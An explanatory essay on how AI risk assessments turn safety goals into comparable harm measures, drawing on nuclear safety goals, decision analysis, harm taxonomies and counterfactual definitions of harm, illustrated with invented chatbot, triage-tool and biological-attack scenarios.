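# Measuring harm in AI risk assessment, from safety goals to comparable numbers

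## What it takes to turn a safety goal into a number

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how bad that harm would be and how likely it is. Companies use these assessments to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and regulators use them to decide which systems need rules. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, lists two uses for the results: prioritizing risks and telling whether a risk has crossed a threshold that demands action. Both uses require comparing one amount of harm with another.

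Most assessments start from a value that nobody disputes, such as protecting life and health. That value is not enough to rank risks, because two people who hold it equally sincerely can put the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a safety team can afford to fix only one of two systems: a companion chatbot that deepens depression in some of its users, or a hospital triage tool that might one day send dying patients to the back of the queue. Both threaten life and health, so the team must decide whether a month of depression counts at all, how many such months matter as much as one death, and whether harm that is happening now comes before harm that may never happen.

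Nuclear regulators faced this problem decades earlier. In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for "adequate protection" of public health and safety without defining the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), from its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what followed. In 1986 the commission set the goal that people should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and attached two numbers to it. For an average person within one mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

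Those two sentences rest on several decisions, none of which follows from the phrase "no significant additional risk". The 1983 version of the cancer objective set the radius at 50 miles. "Life and health" was narrowed to deaths, so illnesses that patients survive are not counted. The commission's advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective concerns individual risk, because it does not depend on how many people the plant affects. A plant near a village and a plant near a city can therefore meet it by the same margin, though an accident at the plant near the city would kill far more people.

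### From a value to a comparison

Turning a value into a ranking takes a series of decisions. The unit of analysis is a risk scenario, which describes a chain of events leading from an AI system to harm, with a likelihood and consequences.

| Step | What someone has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What matters | Protect life and health |
| Objective | What to achieve, and in which direction | Minimise deaths |
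| Measure | Which quantity shows how far one has got | Extra deaths in a year |
| Severity | How bad the consequences are if the scenario happens | 40 deaths |
| Likelihood | How probable the scenario is over a stated period | 1 in 10 in a year |
| Comparison | Which rule puts scenarios in order | More expected deaths ranks higher |

People often disagree about the size of a risk because they measure it differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the harm that cybercrime would do without AI at about $500 billion a year worldwide, using an estimate that includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Someone who wants to reduce the harm from cybercrime could use either figure, though the first is about thirty times the second.

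Much AI assessment does not measure severity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds on what a model can do. A capability, however, is only the source of a risk. Benchmarks also tend to leave out severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the AI safety benchmarks it surveyed rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions. Such a test counts an insult to the tester and working instructions for a toxin as one failure each. The pass rate is a proxy measure, which tracks something linked to the objective instead of the objective itself.

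### Risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives

The standard definition of risk already depends on objectives. ISO 31000, the risk management guideline of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's rail agency, reproduces the definition with its three notes. According to the notes, an effect is a deviation from what one expected, and it can be good, bad or both. Objectives can be of different kinds and can apply at different levels. People usually express risk in terms of its sources, the events that might occur, their consequences and their likelihood. The wording dates from 2018, and ISO's *Risk management* lists a committee draft of a third edition that will replace the current one.

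Under this definition, there is no risk without an objective. CAUL's *Risk assessment process*, a textbook chapter on workplace safety, therefore puts the objectives of the organisation or system first in its list of questions and the amount of uncertainty second. The same chatbot can pose a small risk to a company whose objective is to stay out of court and a large one to a health ministry whose objective is fewer suicides. Both assessments can be correct, but their numbers will not be comparable until the company and the ministry agree on an objective.

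AI safety work mostly uses a narrower idea of risk that leaves out unexpected benefits. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and it is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. Safety engineers also distinguish risks from hazards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm; assessing the risk also requires asking how probable and how severe that harm is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. A dangerous AI capability is likewise a hazard, and a threshold on capability leaves out the safeguards that affect how much risk it poses.

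### Expected harm

Kaplan and Garrick reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answers make a list of scenarios, each with a probability and an amount of damage. To get from the list to a single number, the usual method is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. The total is the expected harm:

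expected harm = (probability × harm) of the first scenario + (probability × harm) of the second + …

Suppose an ambulance dispatch system has a 1 in 20 chance this year of a fault that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 10 chance of a separate fault that kills 10. The expected deaths are 0.05 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 + 1 = 4. Four is the average over a very long run of such years, most of which would pass with no deaths. The result also has a unit. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives an example in which a yearly probability is multiplied by a loss in euros, so the result is in euros per year.

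When people attempt a harmful act repeatedly, as with cyberattacks, it helps to separate the number of attempts from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, measured in a unit they fix beforehand. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Murray and colleagues use the same three factors and measure harm from cyberattacks in US dollars. They do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. This is a real limit, because some of the harms people attribute to AI are of this kind.

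Another problem with expected harm is that it can be small even for a catastrophe if the probability is tiny, so a regulator who looks only at expected harm would classify the risk as minimal. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe an alternative they call severity-first, which sorts systems by severity and estimates probability only for those above a severity threshold. They argue that the AI Act already works roughly this way, because it bans some practices regardless of how likely harm is. Starting from probability instead would put a different set of systems in the high-risk class.

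### Scales that rank and scales that add

Multiplying and adding are legitimate only for numbers on an additive scale, such as a count of deaths. Zero means no deaths, and the step from 10 deaths to 20 is as large as the step from 110 to 120, so sums and averages have a plain meaning. Money and years of life are also additive scales.

Many risk assessments produce words instead of numbers. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes that a qualitative assessment generally yields adjectives, such as "small" or "bigger than" another risk. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The two words don't show whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, because the scale is ordinal, meaning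 that it ranks risks without measuring how far apart they are.

Khlaaf's hazard risk index is the product of a hazard's probability and its severity, and she allows the probability to come either from data or from categories that run from "frequent" down to "improbable". With real probabilities and a count of deaths, the product is expected deaths. With numbered categories, the ranking of hazards can depend on which numbers the assessor chose. Suppose an assessor numbers likelihood from 1 (improbable) to 5 (frequent) and severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic). A catastrophic hazard in the second-lowest likelihood category scores 4 × 2 = 8, and a frequent hazard at the second severity level scores 2 × 5 = 10, so the frequent hazard ranks higher. If the assessor had instead numbered the severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the levels would be in the same order and the numbers would fit the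 categories just as well, but the catastrophic hazard would score 20 and rank above the frequent one.

Gasiola and colleagues defend ordinal scales for fundamental rights, where a price in euros makes little sense but a court can still judge that one interference is more serious than another. Some of the scales they review space their levels geometrically, so that each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. This makes arithmetic possible, but the assessor has to defend the multiple, which is a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another.

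### Three invented scenarios

Three one-year scenarios show how well a count of deaths measures harm. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple, and they do not estimate the harm from any real system.

| Scenario | Likelihood in the year | Deaths if it happens | Other harm if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A companion chatbot with 20 million users worsens some users' mental health | Certain | 10 extra suicides | 2,000 extra six-month episodes of severe depression | 1 × 10 = 10 |
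| B. A hospital triage tool develops a fault | 1 in 10 | 40 | 400 serious injuries | 0.1 × 40 = 4 |
| C. Attackers use AI to help carry out a biological attack | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 serious illnesses | 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 |

"Extra" in scenario A means beyond what would have happened without the chatbot. Even without it, some of its 20 million users would become depressed, and some would kill themselves.

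The fixed period matters because, as Gasiola and colleagues warn, a harm can look improbable or probable depending on whether the probability is for a single interaction with an AI system or for any interaction during a whole year. In scenario A, the chance that a given user suffers an extra episode of depression is 2,000 in 20 million, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the chance of the attack in scenario C. An assessor who entered "1 in 10,000" in the likelihood column for both would be treating a harm that is certain to happen to 2,000 people as if it were as unlikely as the attack.

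The figure for C, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, also differs from what a hospital could learn from its fault logs, because no record of past attacks could establish it. A strict frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, might assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred. Gasiola and colleagues note that this would reward a company for collecting little data. Kaplan and Garrick instead treat probability as a degree of belief and calibrate it with a lottery. Giving the attack a probability of 1 in 10,000 means being as confident that it will happen as of drawing one particular coupon, blindfolded, from a well-mixed basket of 10,000.

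On expected deaths, A and C tie at 10 and B comes last at 4. Kaplan and Garrick would not stop at this tie, because they thought that defining risk as "probability times consequence" misleadingly equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They preferred to keep the probability and the consequence side by side. Others have kept the single number and adjusted it. The CAUL chapter quotes a 1981 discussion of a proposal to treat a risk to N people at once as N² times as important as an accident to one person. The writer saw no compelling reason for that particular weight, but he did think deaths in a single event call for some extra weight. The US reactor advisory committee had proposed a much milder weight in 1980. Any such weighting would rank C as a worse risk than A.

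Counting harms other than death also breaks the tie, and can do so in either direction. If only physical harm counts, C's 300,000 serious illnesses put it ahead. If depression also counts, A has 2,000 episodes that are certain to happen, and the full ranking depends on the weight given to an episode relative to an injury or a death.

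## Choosing the objectives and a measure for each

It is safer to decide which harms to count, and how to measure them, before comparing scenarios. An assessor who sees the figures first can choose harms that break the tie between scenarios A and C whichever way is convenient.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney sets out a procedure for choosing objectives and measures. He complains that most people work backwards, collecting the available options first and thinking about what they want only when they weigh the pros and cons. An AI company makes this mistake if it begins by asking which jailbreak filter to buy. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) It has assumed that a filter is the answer before saying what harm it wants to prevent.

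### From a list of worries to a list of ends

The procedure starts with a list of everything one cares about in the decision. According to research that Keeney cites, people typically list only half of the values that matter to them in an important decision, and the ones they miss matter to them about as much as the ones they name. He advises writing a wish list, which often takes less than 15 minutes, and then doubling its length. Asking what is good or bad about a real or imaginary option helps, as does looking through the organisation's mission statement. If several people have a stake in the decision, each should write a list alone, because people in a group anchor on one another's ideas.

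A ready-made list can also remind people of objectives they have forgotten. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), a study of an institution's future energy supply, the researchers interviewed stakeholders individually, used a master list of objectives to prompt them, and ended up with 11 measures.

The next step is to rewrite each item as a verb and an object. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer". For a chatbot, "wellbeing" might become "minimise severe depression among users", which makes clear whose wellbeing is at stake and which direction of change is better.

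The next step is to ask why each objective matters. Suppose a company is choosing safeguards for a general-purpose chatbot, and someone has written "reduce jailbreaks" as an objective. Reducing jailbreaks matters because fewer people will get working instructions for a weapon, so fewer attacks will succeed and fewer people will die. The questions stop there because few people feel a need to explain why fewer deaths would be good. "Minimise deaths" is therefore an end, which Keeney calls a fundamental objective, and "reduce jailbreaks" is a means to it.

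| Item on the list | As a verb and an object | Why it matters | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Reduce jailbreaks | Fewer people get help with an attack | Means |
| Testing | Test every model for misuse before release | The company finds weaknesses before attackers do | Means |
| Crisis support | Refer suicidal users to a crisis line | Some users who would have died will live | Means |
| Lives | Minimise deaths | In itself | End |
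| Mental health | Minimise severe depression among users | In itself | End |
| Privacy | Keep users' conversations private | In itself, for many people | End |

The answers depend partly on who is deciding. Keeney counts revenue among the ends for a pipeline company, but a safety regulator would leave it out. They also depend on what the decision-maker can change. In his 1992 book, Keeney describes a regulator that could aim to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it or the illness it causes. Each aim is broader than the one before and allows more ways to act. Similarly, the team that maintains a jailbreak filter can do little except reduce jailbreaks, while the company's board could also restrict access to the model or decide not to release it. The board should therefore judge its options by deaths, even if it gives the filter team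 a narrower target.

### Why the means drop out

Once the ends are clear, the final evaluation should score only them, because scoring the means as well would count the same benefit twice. Suppose a company can afford one of two safeguards. The first stops 90 percent of jailbreaks, mostly attempts to make the chatbot swear, and prevents one expected death a year. The second stops only 10 percent, but these are the dangerous ones, and it prevents three expected deaths a year. If the company gives one point for each death prevented and one point for every 20 percent of jailbreaks stopped, the first safeguard scores 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 and the second scores 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the company buys the one that saves fewer lives. The count of deaths already includes any benefit from stopping jailbreaks, so the extra points either count that benefit again or give credit for stopping jailbreaks that would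 have done no harm.

The means are still useful for thinking of options and working out what each would do. NASA's risk management handbook (2025) puts the two kinds of objective in separate diagrams. A hierarchy of ends divides "maximize safety" into minimising loss of life, serious injuries and minor injuries. A network of means shows ways to achieve these ends, such as educating the public and enforcing traffic laws. By this reasoning, most fixed safety standards are means, because they prescribe techniques.

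Some objectives implicitly assume a particular solution. NASA's example is "minimize slag formation", which makes sense only for a rocket that burns solid propellant. "Minimise harmful replies that get past the output filter" has the same fault, because assessors cannot use it to compare a chatbot that has an output filter with one that was never trained on the dangerous material.

NASA also rules out "minimize risk" as a separate objective. Its handbook defines risk as the chance of falling short on some other objective, so every objective already has its own risk. An AI company that lists both "minimise deaths" and "minimise misuse risk" is probably counting the same deaths twice.

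### Natural, constructed and proxy measures

Each objective now needs a measure. NASA sorts measures by whether they represent the objective directly and whether one can establish their value by observation or calculation rather than by judgement.

- A natural measure has both properties. Cost in dollars is a natural measure for "minimise cost", and the number of deaths is one for "minimise deaths".
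- A constructed measure is direct but relies on judgement. Someone writes a scale for the purpose, with a description of each step. NASA's scale for stakeholder support has five, from active opposition up to active advocacy with nobody opposed. Severity levels for AI harm are also constructed measures.
- A proxy measure is indirect but can be observed or calculated. The number of stakeholders who come to the fortnightly status meetings could stand in for their support.

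The same quantity can be a natural measure of one objective and a proxy for another. For example, the probability of losing the crew is a natural measure of astronauts' safety from death and a proxy for their general health.

A natural measure may still have to be calculated with a model. Nobody can count the deaths in scenario C in advance, so an assessor must calculate them from assumptions about the attackers, the pathogen and the response. For such cases, NASA advises making the modelling rules part of the measure's definition. Otherwise, two teams can both report "expected deaths" and mean different things.

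A proxy can improve while the objective it stands for gets worse. Stakeholders who see a project as a threat may come to every meeting to monitor it, so high attendance could be a sign of opposition. More often, a proxy covers only part of what people care about. *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, also by Keeney and published in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who draft them have usually looked at parts per million of each pollutant, though the public also cares about health, visibility and jobs.

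Proxies also make trade-offs harder to judge. Suppose a safeguard would lower a model's score on a test of virology knowledge by ten points and would cost $5 million. To decide whether it is worth the money, readers have to estimate how many would-be attackers the ten-point drop would stop, and how many people those attackers would have killed. The proxy leaves each reader to make these estimates privately. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) recounts that Keeney and his colleague Howard Raiffa argued in 1976 that such inferences may be too complex for people to make consistently.

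### Five tests for a measure

People often choose measures carelessly. *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment*, a review of methods for evaluating medical treatments, found twenty studies that mentioned difficulties or a lack of guidance in defining criteria and building measures for them. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, propose five properties that a good measure should have. In plain terms, they are:

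- **Unambiguous.** People who know what happened would all arrive at the same figure, and the figure tells a reader what happened.
- **Comprehensive.** The measure covers the full range of outcomes that the objective concerns, and the value judgements built into it are acceptable.
- **Direct.** It describes the outcome people care about.
- **Operational.** Assessors can get the data, and can use the measure to judge trade-offs.
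- **Understandable.** The people who must act on the figure can grasp it and explain it to others.

The table applies these tests to four measures that an AI risk assessment might use for the objective "minimise loss of life".

| Test | Deaths | Life years lost | Serious incidents reported | Score on a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Yes, given a rule for which deaths the AI system caused | Yes, given the same rule and a table of life expectancy | No; it depends on who reports and what they call serious | The score is exact, but it could go with almost any number of deaths |
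| Comprehensive | Covers every death, but ignores age | Covers every death and how early it came | Misses unreported harm, and one report may cover one death or a thousand | Covers one route to harm |
| Direct | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Operational | Hard when deaths are rare or difficult to attribute | Harder, because it also needs ages | Easy where a reporting system exists | Easy, and possible before release |
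| Understandable | Yes | Yes, after a short explanation | Seems so, but a rise could mean more harm or better reporting | Mainly to specialists |

Deaths do well as a measure on every test except the operational one, because a small increase is very hard to detect. Scenario A has 10 extra suicides among 20 million users. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users, or 2,000 people, would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot. That total would typically vary by about 45 in either direction by chance (the square root of 2,000), so the company couldn't detect 10 extra deaths from the total alone. It would need other evidence, such as a comparison between similar people who do and do not use the chatbot, or a close study of individual cases.

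Reported incidents are easier to collect, but the counts depend as much on how they are collected as on how much harm occurs. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, compare two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Both show a steep rise in AI incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because they define AI harm differently and gather reports in different ways. Companies also have little reason to report their own failures. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that reporting exposes companies to legal and financial trouble, and that without legislation or reporting standards, nothing pushes them to do it.

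The capability score is the weakest of the four measures of harm, but it is popular for a good reason, which is that it is available before anyone has died. For a harm like the attack in scenario C, a direct measure would be available only after the attack. It is sensible to use the score as one input to an estimate of expected deaths, along with the number of people likely to try and the safeguards in their way. That estimate will be uncertain, but it can be compared with the harm from a chatbot or a triage tool because it will be in the same unit.

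### Deaths or life years

Deaths and life years lost are both natural, direct measures of loss of life, but they can rank two harms in opposite orders. In the 1992 book, Keeney compares the death of a ten-year-old with the death of an eighty-year-old. Counting deaths gives each the same weight, but counting life years lost gives the child's death eleven times the weight if the child would otherwise have lived another 66 years and the older person another 6.

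Suppose the hospital triage tool in scenario B could develop either of two faults, and the hospital has time to prevent only one. The first would kill 3 ten-year-olds, each with 66 years left to live, and the second would kill 20 eighty-year-olds, each with 6 years left. The second fault is far worse measured by deaths (20 to 3), but the first is worse measured by life years lost (3 × 66 = 198 to 20 × 6 = 120). More data about the faults won't settle which one to prevent, because the two measures reflect different views about what makes a death bad.

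The argument for counting deaths is that each person has an equal claim to protection. An eighty-year-old also wants to go on living, and a public body that discounts her death implies that her safety matters less. Counting life years can also penalise people who are already disadvantaged. If the assessor uses each person's actual life expectancy, the death of a poor or chronically ill person counts for less than the death of a rich, healthy person of the same age. A standard life table, which gives everyone of the same age the same remaining years, removes that objection but not the one about age. Officials have met strong feelings about valuing deaths by age, and in 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency dropped cost studies that did so.

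The argument for counting life years is that everybody dies, so we can only postpone deaths, and a fatal fault shortens its victims' lives. In a count of deaths, a triage error that makes a dying patient die two days early is equal to one that kills a healthy child. The early death is a real harm, but it is hard to believe that it is as bad as the child's. Many people, including many old people, would rather save the child if they could save only one.

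The choice also matters for the three scenarios. Suppose, for this example only, that victims lose an average of 50 years of life in scenario A, where many users are young; 10 years in scenario B, where the victims are hospital patients; and 40 years in scenario C, where the attack hits people of all ages.

| Scenario | Expected deaths | Years lost per death | Expected life years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
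| A. Companion chatbot | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| B. Hospital triage tool | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| C. Biological attack | 10 | 40 | 400 |

A and C no longer tie, although the scenarios haven't changed. The gap between B and the other two has also grown, from a factor of 2.5 to ten or more.

An assessor who does not want to choose can report both measures. If both give the same ranking, the disagreement about age does not affect the decision, and if the rankings differ, the decision-maker at least knows that the decision depends on a question of values. The assessor can also split the objective, as NASA's example hierarchy does by listing adults and children separately. This keeps the raw counts visible, and anyone who wants to give children extra weight has to state how much. The DALY (disability-adjusted life year), which adds years of ill health to years of life lost, builds in the judgement that years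 are what matter.

### How long the list should be

Loss of life is only one of many kinds of harm that AI systems can cause. Several groups have published taxonomies, or organised lists, of these harms. Abercrombie and colleagues based theirs on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository. Their taxonomy has 9 categories and 69 sub-categories, and they revised it repeatedly after volunteers tried to classify real cases and disagreed. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) lists at least 66 types of harm in 11 categories, from bodily injury to space and planetary systems.

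These lists make good checklists. An engineer who has thought only about weapons may see "social isolation" and remember the companion chatbot. But no list will be complete. A United Nations advisory body, quoted by Abercrombie and colleagues, called the search for a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". The source of a list also limits what is on it. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately concentrated on near-term and documented harms, so their list suits scenario A better than the unprecedented attack in scenario C.

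The taxonomies make poor scoring sheets because they mix means with ends and their entries overlap. Khan and Prithula's list has separate entries for disease and for failures of water and sanitation. If attackers poison a town's water and 50 people fall ill, a scorer who adds up the entries will count the illnesses twice. A scam that empties someone's bank account also fits both "Loss of Money and Assets" and the entry for fraud and scams. Khan and Prithula checked whether removing any category would leave some harm that the others could not express, but a category can pass that test and still overlap with others. Asking why each entry matters removes most of the duplication. The failure of the water supply, for example, matters largely because people fall ill or go without water.

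Hoffmann and Frase organise the list differently, separating tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or loss of trust. Observers agree much more readily about whether a tangible harm occurred, so data on tangible harms are more consistent. That is a good reason to record the two kinds separately, but not to leave out intangible harm. An assessment limited to tangible harm would omit the 2,000 episodes of severe depression in scenario A, which are most of the harm that chatbot does to people. Hoffmann and Frase's framework includes both kinds, along with an "Other" category for harms that nobody foresaw.

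Analysts in other fields tend to settle on about a dozen objectives. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* recommends fewer than 15. *A multicriteria decision analysis framework for developing and evaluating coastal retreat policy* uses 15, grouped into five families so that residents and officials can keep track of them. With more than about 15, people struggle to keep the trade-offs in mind and fill in the list as a formality. A short list can still cover a wide range of concerns. Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2017), in *A value model for evaluating homeland security decisions*, name objectives that they think essentially everyone accepts, ranging from minimising deaths from terrorism to protecting civil liberties and sparing the public inconvenience.

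To shorten a list, NASA suggests asking of each objective whether leaving it out could change the decision. For the three scenarios, depression clearly passes, because it could put A ahead of C. Financial loss fails because none of the scenarios specifies any, but it would return to the list if someone added a scenario about bank fraud. NASA warns that objectives that fail individually can still matter together, so it is worth testing the discarded ones again as a group. It also matters who applies the test. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, kept an objective if at least one expert rated it "essential". This rule protects concerns that a majority vote would tend to remove because only one person understands them, such as a psychiatrist's worry about dependence on a chatbot.

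### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that passes all five tests at first can become misleading once people have a reason to improve the figure. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen at a company in a year and staff report 60 of them. The company then ties bonuses to halving the number of reported incidents. The next year, 110 incidents happen and staff report 30. Reported incidents have halved even though actual incidents have risen by 10%. This can happen without anyone lying, if managers become stricter about what counts as "serious".

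Proxies are especially vulnerable because there is usually a way to improve the proxy without advancing the objective. A developer can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by training it to refuse questions that resemble the test's, but an attacker who words the request differently will get as much help as before. In scenario A, a company might aim to reduce the number of conversations about suicide, and the easiest way is to have the chatbot change the subject. Users in crisis would then lose a chance to be directed to help, so suicides could rise even as the number of conversations fell.

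*Improving the Quality of Quality Measurement* (Birkmeyer, Kerr and Dimick, 2006) suggests that a health care measure is good enough if acting on it leads to a net improvement, counting indirect harm. It adds that a measure that works well for steering patients to the best hospitals may work badly for improving hospital care. By the same reasoning, a capability score can be useful for deciding which models need closer study and still be a bad target for their developers. Keeping some test questions secret and having someone outside the development team run the test both make the score harder to manipulate.

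Even a count of deaths can mislead if its definition leaves a gap. A hospital that judges its triage tool by deaths on the premises can improve the figure by transferring dying patients elsewhere. Counting every death within 30 days of arrival, wherever it happens, would close that gap, though it would still miss later deaths.

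## Deciding which deaths and injuries to count

A measure such as "deaths in a year" does not specify which deaths to count. Two assessors can study the same chatbot and agree on every fact about the users who died, yet one may report 3 deaths and the other 30, because the first counts only users whom the chatbot encouraged to die and the second counts everyone who had used it in the week they died. Assessors need to agree on five counting rules before they estimate anything.

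| Rule | What the assessor writes down | Example for a hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Link | How the AI system must be connected to the harm | The patient would have lived if the tool had ranked them correctly |
| Comparison | What would have happened otherwise | The same hospital with nurses doing the triage |
| Period | Which dates count | Patients who arrive during the year and die within 30 days |
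| People | Whose deaths and injuries count | Everyone who comes to the emergency department, including those who give up and leave |
| Near misses | Whether harm that almost happened counts | Yes, but in a separate list |

### The link between the AI system and the harm

Hoffmann and Frase wrote their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under its definition, an AI harm has four elements:

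1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place, that experienced
2. a harm event, or a harm issue (harm that has not happened but reasonably could), that
3. has a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element excludes the most cases. It requires that the harm would not have happened if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, though the system need not be the only cause. Lawyers and philosophers call this a but-for test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this crash as an AI harm, although the train ran on AI. They count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised her too late.

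The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, accepts a looser link between an AI system and harm than CSET does. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Suppose a triage tool sends too many patients to one ward, where an overworked nurse gives a patient the wrong drug and the patient dies. The tool led to the death indirectly, so the event is an incident under the OECD's definition. An assessor using CSET's definition would have to decide whether the chain of events from the tool to the drug was clear enough.

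An AI system can still contribute to a harm when a person makes a decision in between. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later study of more than 200 cases, lists failures of human oversight as one of six ways in which AI systems lead to harm. In one example, a company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before the company ruled a test invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled people's visas. A count that excluded harms whenever a person had approved the decision would miss most of the harm done by systems that only give advice.

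But-for tests also go wrong when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose two dispatch systems from different companies both mistakenly cancel the same ambulance, and the patient dies. Either error alone would have stopped the ambulance, so each company can truthfully report that the patient would have died anyway, and the death appears in neither total. A counting rule can prevent this by treating the two errors together as the cause and recording one death against both.

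### Near misses

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate near misses with a self-driving car that cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car drives through the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone another day. The OECD's term "hazard" covers both the near miss and the harm issue.

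The car is equally faulty in all three cases, so near misses are good evidence about how likely a harm is. They should not be counted as deaths, but they can help to estimate the number of deaths. If there is typically one fatal collision for every 50 near misses of this kind, we can estimate about 4 deaths from 200 near misses in a year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven choices in designing such a system. EU law makes this choice in its definition of a "serious incident". Lists of incidents miss harm that is too diffuse to appear as separate events.

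### Worse off than in which alternative?

Saying that an AI system harmed someone usually means that the person is worse off than they would have been in some alternative situation. The choice of alternative affects how large the harm is and sometimes whether there was any.

In Scenario B, the triage tool's fault is expected to cause 4 deaths a year. Suppose, for this example only, that the nurses who used to do the triage made mistakes that killed 6 patients a year, and that the tool makes no other fatal mistakes. The tool then causes 4 more deaths a year than it would without the fault, but 2 fewer than the nurses did. A hospital needs the first figure to decide how much to spend on repairing the fault, and the second to decide whether to replace its nurses with the tool.

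Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give a formal definition. They assign each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the person. They also set a default utility, and an outcome counts as harmful only if it falls below that default. An action then harms someone if it caused the actual outcome rather than a better one, and the actual outcome is worse than the default. The amount is

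harm = the lower of (default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − utility of the actual outcome

or zero if that is negative. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm is used. Suppose that the default for a patient is 10 more years of life, that the best alternative open to the hospital would have given her 6, and that its actual decision gave her 1. The harm is 6 − 1 = 5 years. If an experimental operation would have given her 30 years, the harm is 10 − 1 = 9, because falling short of more than the default does not count as harm.

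Their example of two treatments shows why they reject a simple but-for test. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 20 percent of patients die, yet doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
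|---|---|---|
| Patients who die | 20% | 20% |
| Patients harmed, by a but-for comparison with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The but-for figures come from an earlier proposal by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which compares each treatment with doing nothing. Treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than doing nothing, so by this test it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients, but half of them would have died of the disease anyway, so the test counts only the other half. This is hard to accept, because the treatment killed all of them, including those the disease would otherwise have killed. Beckers and colleagues therefore count the full 20 percent.

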